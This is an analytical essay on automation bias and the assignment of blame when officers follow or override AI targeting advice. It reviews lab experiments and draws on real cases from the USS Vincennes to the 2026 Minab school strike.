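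In a military decision, the two mistakes rarely do the same harm. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that without AI advice a wrongful strike would bring nine times as much blame as a missed target. If observers then adjusted the blame for the AI's advice in the same proportion as these jurors did, the threshold for following a recommendation to strike would fall from 0.9 to (9 × 50) / (9 × 50 + 75), or about 0.86. The officer would still be very cautious about killing civilians, and the AI's support would make only a small difference.

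This calculation uses figures from a hospital experiment in which every radiologist's error was a miss. Participants did not judge a radiologist who accepted a false alarm and ordered a harmful treatment, the counterpart of bombing an innocent family on a machine's advice. Tobia and colleagues did include harmful treatments that the AI had recommended, but in their scenario either dose harmed the same patient. A military version would need to include both a wrongful strike and a missed target, each with the AI's support and against its advice.

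### Why lay jurors are poor stand-ins for superiors

Superiors, investigators or, much more rarely, a court-martial panel usually decide what happens to an officer. Unlike them, the mock jurors each read a short scenario alone and then gave an answer. Tobia and colleagues point out that real jurors would hear experts argue for and against taking the AI's advice. Researchers also cannot easily check the ratings against real cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has only just received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

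The mock jurors were also deciding a civil malpractice case, in which the question is whether a doctor was careless enough to owe the patient compensation. A court martial is a criminal trial, so a panel might think an officer careless and still acquit. But a superior can write a damaging evaluation or remove an officer from command without proving a crime. The jurors' judgments might therefore overstate an officer's risk of conviction and be little help in estimating the risk to the officer's career.

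Military judges would usually know more about the work than the public. The German physicians are the best available guide to how this matters, because they were professionals judging a colleague. They were more lenient than the American public, by 0.67 points on average, but they too thought it less reasonable to reject the AI's advice than to accept it. However, all the physicians came from four academic hospitals, and they may have had less experience of giving evidence than court-appointed experts.

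Officers who have seen a targeting system fail in training might be more lenient toward someone who overrode it, as Bernstein's participants were toward radiologists once they knew about the AI's errors. But Moshkina and Arkin's survey suggests that officers may show little sympathy for a colleague whose machine makes a lethal error.

Superiors may also have a motive to shift blame downwards, as Filler and Simpson warn, whereas the mock jurors had no stake in the outcome. If a strike made the news, public anger could still affect an officer's career by putting pressure on the people who decide what happens to the officer.

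## Experiments on accountability and reliance on machine advice

Mock jurors can indicate how much blame an officer might face, but not whether expecting blame changes what the officer does. To test that, researchers need to give two groups the same machine and hold only one group accountable for its decisions. Few have done this, and apart from one group of professional pilots, their participants were mostly students and other civilians. The researchers varied accountability but did not measure what punishment participants expected.

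### Students and an unreliable cockpit aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students flew a simulated aircraft with help from an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on related experiments, describes the task. Students use a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on a symbol for the aircraft. They also watch a set of gauges and a map, pressing one button when a gauge enters its red zone and another when the aircraft passes a marked point on the map. The aid announces these events and recommends a response. Students know that the aid can be wrong and that the gauges and map are always right.

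In the task, students make an omission error when they miss an event because the aid fails to announce it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation that the gauges or the map contradict.

Skitka's report shows how common these errors are in an experiment that did not vary accountability. She had 80 students respond to 100 events over about an hour and gave half of them the aid. The aid failed to announce six of the events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong recommendations. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, and only one student followed none. Exaggerated faith in the aid's reliability does not explain these errors, because the students thought its recommendations were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Students with the aid still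 did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with about 84 for those without it.

In the 2000 experiment, students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds than students who did not have to answer for anything.

The threshold model helps to explain why. If a gauge that is never wrong contradicts the aid, the aid's chance of being right (p) is zero, and a student who has looked at the gauge has no reason to follow the aid, whatever the penalties. Accountability for accuracy also raises the penalties for both kinds of mistake, which leaves the ratio of F to O roughly unchanged. Accountability therefore probably worked by making students look at the gauges more often.

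*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a machine without consulting easily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they follow it despite knowing of that evidence. The article associates the weak form with negligence. Accountability should reduce the weak form, because someone may ask officers whether they checked the evidence. Its effect on the strong form is harder to predict. An officer who has seen video that contradicts the software may still follow the software if he or she thinks an inquiry would more readily forgive that choice.

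### Pilots who already had to answer

The effect is less clear among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, put pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits through simulated flights in which they could make the same two errors. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also found less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

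One possible reason for the null result is that pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, so an experimenter who asks them to justify themselves adds little pressure. If the same is true of officers, expected blame may already be making them careful, and threatening more of it would change little. Another possibility is that careful people both check their instruments and describe themselves as accountable. In that case the feeling of accountability did not cause the checking, and an armed force would gain more by selecting and training officers to be careful than by threatening them with blame. Mosier and colleagues made the comparison after the experiment and did not randomly assign pilots to feel accountable, so their result fits either explanation.

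Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that in earlier experiments the researcher posed as an authority figure and stayed in the room. The researcher's presence could raise compliance by itself, and most workers do not have a supervisor beside them all day. He had 40 people play a simulation in which they could share resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that they would be interviewed afterwards, and the other half that he was not collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in both players' scores. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, appear to describe the same experiment, and their title indicates that the people who expected an interview shared more.

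Wilkins also asked participants how prepared they were to justify their decisions, and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. The promised interview may have changed participants' behaviour without making them feel more accountable, or one question may be too crude a measure. Sharing resources with a partner also differs from accepting its advice.

Wilkins found only two published experiments on accountability and automation, the one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick and a 2017 one by Shah and Bliss. Both reported benefits. His count leaves out the experiment with pilots, so it makes the evidence for accountability look more consistent than it is.

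### Answering for the method or the result

None of these experiments compared process accountability with outcome accountability. The closest direct comparison comes from a study of forecasting without machine advice. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* had more than a thousand people make forecasts for ten months and randomly assigned them to answer for their methods, their results, both or neither.

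Forecasters who were held accountable did better than those who were not. Those accountable for their results were more accurate than those accountable for their methods (process accountability), and the gap grew over time. By contrast, most of the experiments that Patil and colleagues summarised favoured process accountability. Forecasters accountable for their methods did share knowledge more effectively, which made observers more accurate. Those accountable for both were more accurate than the methods group and shared knowledge more effectively than the results group.

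Ten months of forecasts probably gave people many chances to learn which of their habits worked. An officer who approves strikes may rarely find out who was hit, and could be punished for a bad result without learning how to avoid another. Outcome accountability seems most likely to help a unit that can investigate its strikes quickly and tell the officers what it finds.

The people an officer answers to may also have views about machines. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, compare managers' reliance on human and algorithmic advice in two settings, one with more accountability to others. They note that trying to anticipate a third party's preferences can lead people to make worse decisions. A captain who knows that the colonel championed the targeting software has a reason to follow it that is unrelated to its accuracy.

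No researcher appears to have raised the penalty for overriding a machine while keeping the penalty for following it the same. That experiment would test the blame asymmetry directly. A simple version could use Skitka's flight task with less reliable gauges, so that students who checked them would still be unsure. One group would have to explain every wrong override to an instructor, a second group every wrong acceptance, and a third group both. If fear of blame works as the threshold model predicts, the first group should follow the aid more than the third does, and the second group should follow it less.

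### How much of a decision belongs to the person

To match blame to control, an inquiry would need a way to measure control. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) propose a measure of causal responsibility based on how well an observer could predict a person's actions from the machine's output alone. The person's responsibility is zero if the prediction is perfect, because the machine then determines what the person does, and full if the output doesn't help the observer predict at all.

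The formula is:

Responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the person's action and Y is the machine's output. The entropy H(X) is a standard measure of uncertainty about the person's action. For actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …). H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the machine's output.

Suppose a system recommends a strike in 50 cases and holding fire in another 50. An officer follows it in 45 cases of each kind and overrides it in five. The officer therefore strikes 50 times, so an observer who can't see the system's output could only guess at each action, and H(X) is 1. An observer who sees the output can predict the officer's action nine times in ten, so H(X | Y) is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47. The officer's responsibility is 47 per cent. If the officer had overridden the system in only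 one case in a hundred, it would have been about 8 per cent.

An officer who overrides one recommendation in ten scores nearly 50 per cent, so the figure is not the share of decisions made independently. It also does not measure the quality of the officer's decisions. An officer who flips a coin every time scores 100 per cent, while one who carefully checks every recommendation and finds them all correct scores zero, the same as one who approves them all unread. If the system recommends only strikes and the officer approves them all, H(X) is zero and the score is undefined.

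Douer and Meyer use the formula to calculate two scores. Measured responsibility is based on what a person actually did. Theoretical responsibility is the score the person would get by combining their own information with the machine's in the best possible way, given how good the person and the machine each are at the task.

Their first experiment compared the two among 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played factory inspectors. In each trial, a student judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A classification system gave advice as a red or green signal. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. The researchers made the overlap large for half of the students, which made them poor inspectors, and small for the rest. Each student worked with a weak system, which classified 69 per cent of items correctly, and a strong one, which classified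 87 per cent correctly. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

| Student | System | Theoretical responsibility (per cent) | Measured responsibility (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor inspector | Weak | 69 | 77 |
| Poor inspector | Strong | 12 | 46 |
| Good inspector | Weak | 87 | 85 |
| Good inspector | Strong | 47 | 60 |

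The two scores were fairly close except when poor inspectors had the strong system. They should have left nearly everything to it, but they kept relying on their own eyes and would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the signal. This looks like algorithm aversion. These students were not avoiding blame, because they lost the same number of points for a mistake whatever the system had advised. An officer who overrides a better system may likewise be overconfident rather than trying to avoid blame.

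Skitka's students made the opposite mistake with their cockpit aid, possibly because they had more to do. They had to keep a circle centred while watching several instruments, so every check took attention away from their other tasks, whereas the students in Tel Aviv only had to look at the rectangle. An overworked targeting officer is probably more like Skitka's students.

Across this experiment and a second one, theoretical responsibility correlated strongly with both measured responsibility and the students' own ratings. The students mostly rated how much they had relied on the system, so the ratings show that people have a fair idea of their own contribution. It remains unclear from these ratings how guilty students would feel about an error or how much blame they would expect.

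The two scores together could help identify someone in a moral crumple zone. Suppose an operator with blurry video works with a very accurate system, and the theoretical score is 12 per cent. If a strike goes wrong and an inquiry puts nearly all the blame on the operator, the score is evidence that even an ideal operator could have contributed little. If the theoretical score is instead 87 per cent and the measured score is 5 per cent, the operator had good information of their own and hardly used it, so the low measured score does not excuse them.

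Responsibility scores are averages over many decisions, so an operator with a score of 12 per cent does not necessarily deserve 12 per cent of the blame for a particular decision. An operator with a low score might have had a clear view of a truck that turned out to be carrying a family. The theoretical score also depends on testing both the operator and the system under realistic conditions, which is difficult when an enemy keeps adapting.

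### One option or several

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how responsible people feel when software limits their choices. The 274 participants, recruited online, oversaw a delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. In each situation, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions shown on the screen or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI had greyed out none, two, four or five of the actions as unsafe. The correct action was available in every situation except the last, in which every action led to a crash.

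Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible than any other group. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about the situation. Whether participants had two, four or six options made no significant difference. The one-option group also chose better and faster than the others in the earlier situations, so the restriction that most improved safety also weakened participants' sense of responsibility.

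Nobody in any group could have prevented the final crash, yet people with two or more options felt more responsible than people with one. Having a choice may be enough to make people feel responsible, even when no option would help. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices". An institution that wanted operators to accept blame for a machine's errors could add options that make no difference to the outcome.

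The single approval button in the truck case resembles the one-option condition, but a commander who refuses to press it stops the strike. In the experiment, rejecting the only action did not save the drone, and participants in all groups rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of their decisions. The commander therefore has a more meaningful choice than these participants did, and might feel more responsible.

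It is less clear whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI. According to the study's summary, their judgements of the AI's responsibility did not change with the number of options, but the results include a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups. Judgements of the developer's responsibility did not change. People with one option may therefore have felt less responsible without holding any other person more responsible. Participants were not asked who would be punished for the crash.

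### Handing over an uncomfortable decision

People can also choose to involve a machine to feel less responsible. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave each participant $10 to divide with another person. Participants could make the transfer themselves or involve ChatGPT, which then told the recipient the code needed for payment. About 35 per cent involved ChatGPT, even though this made the experiment much longer.

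Those who involved the AI gave away significantly less. Generous people were more likely than selfish ones to involve it, so the difference can't be explained by selfish people choosing the AI more often. Tontrup and Sprigman's explanation is that keeping the money troubles generous people more, so they have more to gain from sharing responsibility with the AI. Participants who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it, which fits this explanation, though some may have decided that the AI was responsible only after using it.

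These participants mostly escaped their own conscience, since the recipient could not discipline them. ChatGPT only helped them carry out a decision about money. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warned that weapons interfaces could encourage this kind of "moral buffering", with commanders telling themselves that they only followed the automation. One of her examples is a military mission-planning tool that used a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature.

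The jurors who had to reassign an AI's share of the fault often assigned some of it to a human, so an officer who uses software for this kind of comfort may get no protection from blame.

### A robot that disagrees at random

People may defer to machines even when lives depend on the decision. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission and made the stakes vivid by reminding participants that errors could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies. After they answered, a humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

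The robot gave random opinions, though participants did not know this. It told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. In the first experiment, the 135 participants changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the trials in which the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, only a little better than guessing. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference. In a second experiment with virtual robots, participants again changed their identification in most cases of disagreement.

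Grave stakes alone did not stop participants from deferring to the robot. It is unknown whether the stakes made them defer less, because no group did the same task with trivial stakes. The word "overtrust" is a little harsh. Participants were often unsure of what they had seen, received no feedback, and had reason to think that a robot built to process images would do better than chance. Those who switched to the robot's answer had been less confident in their first answers, and they were no more confident after switching. They seem to have followed the robot without being convinced that it was right.

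Participants who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies. Neither group had punishment to fear, so even in a simulation, reluctance to kill can produce the caution that the threshold model attributes to blame.

### From the laboratory to a headquarters

The finding that accountability makes people check the machine seems the most likely to hold in a military unit, provided that people have clear, independent evidence to check it against. The students in Skitka's experiment had perfectly accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid. A targeting officer may have only a blurred video, or a second report from the same sensor as the software's recommendation, and the threat of an inquiry cannot improve that evidence.

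Experience may not protect officers from a machine's mistakes either. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes very experienced radiologists whose accuracy fell from nearly 80 per cent to 45 per cent when influenced by AI advice, and notes that attempts to reduce automation bias have had limited or mixed success. The West Point cadets, however, rarely changed their answers after advice, so the high rate of deference to Holbrook's robot may not be typical of people with military training.

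The delegation experiment is a poor guide to a unit in which superiors decide whether officers use the software, because its participants were free not to use ChatGPT and nobody would review their choice. The restrictive-support experiment is closer to military work, because an officer often receives a short list of options that someone else has filtered. But an officer with years of training in accountability might still feel responsible when the screen shows only one option.

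Career consequences are the hardest part of accountability to reproduce in an experiment. A student who must justify an hour's work to a researcher risks some embarrassment, while an officer may answer to a superior whose evaluation decides the next promotion. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, because most experiments are short. An officer might become more careful in the first week with a new system and then relax after a thousand uneventful approvals, or grow more cautious after seeing a colleague lose a command.

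Orders could also change the blame asymmetry. If a colonel orders a unit to use a targeting system, an officer who follows its advice can say they obeyed, and one who rejects it may have to explain a departure from the colonel's policy. This would lower F and raise O before anyone had looked at the video. In the experiment by Malle and colleagues, observers put extra blame on a pilot who cancelled a strike his commanders had approved, which suggests observers would react the same way here. None of the accountability experiments gave participants a superior who wanted them to trust the machine.

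## Who was blamed after real failures of machine-aided military decisions

Officers in the field have superiors who want them to trust a machine, and inquiries after disasters show how those superiors behave when things go wrong. Because the inquiry records concern actual blame, they can help show whether officers are right to expect it, but not what anyone expected beforehand.

In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner even though their combat system had tracked it correctly. In 2003 American missile battery crews shot down friendly aircraft that their system had misclassified.

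### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. After hearing of a possible threat, Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes to decide what to do. He fired two missiles, which destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

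Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, examined the data Aegis had recorded. The aircraft had climbed steadily along a commercial route while transmitting a civilian identification code, but sailors in the combat centre had told Captain Rogers that it was descending and gathering speed. One had also reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably because his equipment was still pointed at the airfield and picked up a different aircraft. Fogarty concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. He thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone.

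The crew disregarded correct data from Aegis, but they did not strictly override its advice, because it never recommended holding fire. The design of the displays made the data easier to disregard. A small screen gave the aircraft's altitude as a number, and the large screens did not show whether it was rising or falling. Later analysts have also noted that the system gave the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft that was descending. A sailor who asked for the old number would have read the wrong altitude. Blaming human error leaves out the part that system design played, as it did at Three Mile Island.

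The official blame led to no punishment. Fogarty recommended that the Navy not discipline anyone. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, favoured a letter of censure for the lieutenant commander who coordinated the ship's air defence. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected the letter. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his time in command.

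The Navy had been harsher with a captain who did not fire. In May 1987, fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy reprimanded the captain and the officer who had been running the combat centre, and both careers ended. A captain in the Gulf who compared the two cases could reasonably conclude that holding fire was the greater risk to his career. In the threshold model, that would lower the confidence he needed before shooting. The comparison is imperfect because the Stark's captain lost his own sailors, while Rogers killed foreign civilians. Rogers also could not have compared the two cases before he fired, but he could have learned from the Stark that a captain who held fire might be punished.

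### Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can detect, classify and engage targets with very little human help. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment did not respond to the battery's signal, probably because of a fault. The battery's crew believed they were under attack, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

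The board listed many contributing causes, including overly broad criteria for classifying missiles, the rules of engagement, and the battery's lack of a link to the wider air-defence network. It also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its course was changing.

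On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), commanders had responded to the Tornado's loss by keeping launchers on standby. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired. If that account is right, nobody in the second unit made a separate decision to fire, whereas the crew in Kuwait had deferred to a wrong classification.

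The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and reached conclusions similar to the British board's. It criticised the system's poor ability to identify friendly aircraft, the lack of shared information, and the system's largely automatic operation. Patriot had faced only nine missile attacks, while friendly aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the same skies. Automatic operation might suit a barrage of missiles, but it was dangerous in these conditions.

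Both reviews focused on engineering, doctrine and training rather than on the soldiers at the consoles, which is nearly the opposite of a moral crumple zone. No public record shows that the Army punished the crews, although it may have taken unannounced administrative action.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, spent years studying why the crews had trusted the system so much. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argues that the Army automated the work without preparing people to supervise it. Tests had revealed classification errors as early as the 1980s, but crews still learned to regard the system as reliable. They trained largely through set drills, which taught them to follow a sequence quickly but gave them little practice in recognising when the system was wrong. The Army also moved people between jobs before they could develop the expertise they needed.

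Hawley attributes deference to training and inexperience, which can produce it without any fear of blame. An operator who has never seen the system make a mistake will estimate a high probability, p, that it is right, whatever he or she thinks an inquiry would do. The effect of the shootdowns on later crews is less clear. Some may have become reluctant to fire because they feared killing another friendly pilot or being blamed for it, but there is no firm evidence of either. The best-documented change, the order to keep launchers on standby, came from commanders, so it is not evidence of the crews' own motives.

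### Discipline without AI advice

Two strikes in Afghanistan give some idea of how the American military distributes punishment when no AI was advising the people involved. On 3 October 2015 an AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people. The crew had been looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. Because the aircraft had moved off its planned course, their coordinates pointed to an open field, so they picked the nearby building that best matched a verbal description. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, said the targeting system later pointed to the correct building but the crew kept to the description. Their headquarters received the hospital's coordinates before the attack but failed to recognise that they belonged to a protected site.

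Central Command announced in 2016 that it had disciplined 16 people, including a general. The measures ranged from counselling and retraining to letters of reprimand and removal from command. Nobody faced criminal charges. The investigation found breaches of the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but Central Command said these were not war crimes because the crew had not known that the building was a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières considered the punishments inadequate, although a formal reprimand or removal from command can end an officer's career.

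No one was punished for the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. American personnel had followed Ahmadi's car for hours, believing he was preparing a bombing for the Islamic State. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, found that the team had interpreted what they saw to fit what they expected and that communication had broken down, but he found no violation of law. The commanders who reviewed his report recommended no punishment, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice.

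The two outcomes are consistent with process accountability, since investigators found broken rules in Kunduz but only honest mistakes in Kabul. An officer who noticed this might expect following procedure to offer more protection than being right. But investigators also decide what counts as a breach, and it is easier to show that someone ignored a no-strike list than that a whole team misread a video.

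### Approving machine-generated targets in Gaza

The best-known case in which personnel have described approving targets produced by software is Israel's war in Gaza. For *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the magazines +972 and Local Call, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, they said, the army gave general permission to use Lavender's lists after a sample check found the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and added nothing beyond a stamp of approval.

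At a 10 per cent error rate, 3,700 people on a list of 37,000 would be wrongly marked, although the army did not necessarily attack everyone on it. The sources' accounts suggest that the officers expected little blame for any one of those errors. One said that "mistakes were treated statistically", so an officer who was unsure about a particular person could still proceed because the system was acceptable on average. Another said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made the work easier, but his remark is about how responsible he felt. The remark about statistics is closer to expected blame because it describes an organisation that has accepted a rate of error in advance, but the officer was not asked what would happen to him personally.

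The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. *The Guardian* then reported on a 2023 recording in which the colonel in charge of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find members of Hamas and said that people made the final decisions. The recording undermines the army's denial that it had such software, but does not show how carefully officers checked the output during the later war.

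The dispute affects who could be blamed. If the army's rules required an independent examination but officers in practice gave each target a 20-second glance, an officer who followed the practice broke the rules. Superiors who wanted speed could tolerate this for months, then cite the rules after an error that embarrassed them. The officers would be in a potential crumple zone even if nobody had yet been punished. No disciplinary case against an officer for approving a Lavender target has become public, so it is not publicly known how the army would treat one.

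The Israeli army acted quickly after a drone strike on 1 April 2024 killed seven workers from the aid organisation World Central Kitchen. It dismissed a major and a reserve colonel and reprimanded three more senior commanders, including the head of Southern Command. It attributed the strike to misidentification and breaches of procedure and did not mention an AI recommendation. Most of the victims were foreigners and the strike caused an international outcry, so an officer could not assume that the army would respond the same way to the death of an unknown family in Gaza.

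### The strike on the school in Minab

In the most recent and least settled case, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to Aydogan's *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026).

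Livingstone's (2026) *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* reported that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had once been inside the same compound. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate school entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls and play markings on the ground.

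Outdated intelligence is the best-supported cause of the error. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found that Central Command officers created the target coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and later reports are consistent with this. But the Pentagon has not publicly confirmed the finding or accepted responsibility, and almost everything known about its investigation comes from unnamed officials, who disagree about why nobody caught the error and therefore about who was at fault.

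### Analysts, software or commanders

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) appeared on the news site Semafor less than three weeks after the bombing. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that the analysts who compile target lists were to blame. These analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images, the sources said, and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The base would have been on a list that the military had built up over decades, whereas AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti added that AI might have prevented the error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

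AI may still have played a part in the strike, even if it could have caught the mistake. Officials also told *The New York Times* that new technology was an unlikely cause and spoke of "human error in wartime", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. But the same article calls the role of AI unclear and cites a preliminary assessment that the site was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office had referred the question about AI to Central Command, which declined to answer.

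But officials involved in the internal investigation later told the Los Angeles Times that some staff had relied too heavily on the AI in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for planning and coordinating operations. Someone had entered the site in Maven with its old military classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists, which had once taken staff hours, took several minutes.

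These officials said some staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The students in Skitka's flight task made a similar error when they missed events that their cockpit aid failed to announce. However, the aid was supposed to announce those events, while it is unclear why the staff thought Maven would check the age of its data. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said military users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise.

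An analyst who wrongly assumed that the software was checking the data could become a crumple zone, taking the blame for an assumption that colleagues shared and superiors did not correct. A person familiar with the matter said that after the strike Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence and flag inconsistencies. The change may simply be a sensible improvement, and it does not prove that the company had earlier promised such a check or that the lack of one caused the strike.

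CNN's reporting places the blame higher up the chain of command. Its sources said that the military's targeting databases contained warnings that some records were badly out of date, and that senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets, and that this contributed directly to the bombing of the school. Aydogan's summary of the same reporting adds that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, leaving fixed sites for later.

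The accounts seem to conflict, because in one of them staff were waiting for a warning that never came, while in the other commanders ignored warnings. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in the databases but not in Maven, or if different people saw different screens. Straight Arrow News identifies the databases as MIDB and MARS, an AI-powered system meant to replace MIDB. An analyst's note that the site had changed was in another tool, which was not connected to the official target database. In a letter, 25 senators cite reports that the analyst wrote this note as early as 2019, and that others reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

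If the officials are right, officers made both errors from the truck case in this strike, because they followed a wrong recommendation and set aside correct warnings. Blaming them for "trusting the machine" would then describe only half of what happened. Under the threshold model, commanders may have accepted the risk because they had orders to produce an overwhelming attack and could expect immediate trouble for presenting too few targets, while a mistake at any one of more than 1,000 sites was only a future possibility. This is a guess, since no published account includes testimony from those commanders about what they feared.

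### Months without a public finding

In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation and promised to share the truth "when we have it". He said Central Command had appointed a general from outside the command to lead it (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the investigation was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise-missile base, but was nearing its end (Stewart and Zengerle, Reuters, 2026). His description of the site is hard to reconcile with the fence and separate entrance in the satellite images.

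According to CNN, the investigator had already submitted his findings to Central Command in April. Cohen's sources said the command had "locked down" what service members told the investigators, so commanders still ordering strikes could not learn from it. They also said military leaders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An American official countered that the outside investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved many layers.

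The official's explanation may be true. The database listed the school as a base for about a decade, so many people probably handled the record, and a careful inquiry would need time to establish who should have corrected it. But having so many people involved can also make it easier to punish nobody, because each person can point to a failure that came before or after their own.

Members of Congress mostly asked for information. Albergotti noted that more than 120 Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March to ask about the use of AI in the strikes and whether the Pentagon would investigate the bombing as a war crime. In their letter of 13 July, the senators asked for the full investigation, an unclassified version, a briefing and a plan to prevent similar errors, but named no officer for punishment. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote again on 8 October to complain about a lack of action and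 accountability.

Later that month, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, said Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both chambers contained provisions to force the release of the findings. On 22 November, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item from 72news.ru that relies partly on *The Atlantic*, still described the causes as undisclosed. This source is weak but consistent with the rest of the record. No disciplinary action against anyone involved in the strike appears to have become public by then.

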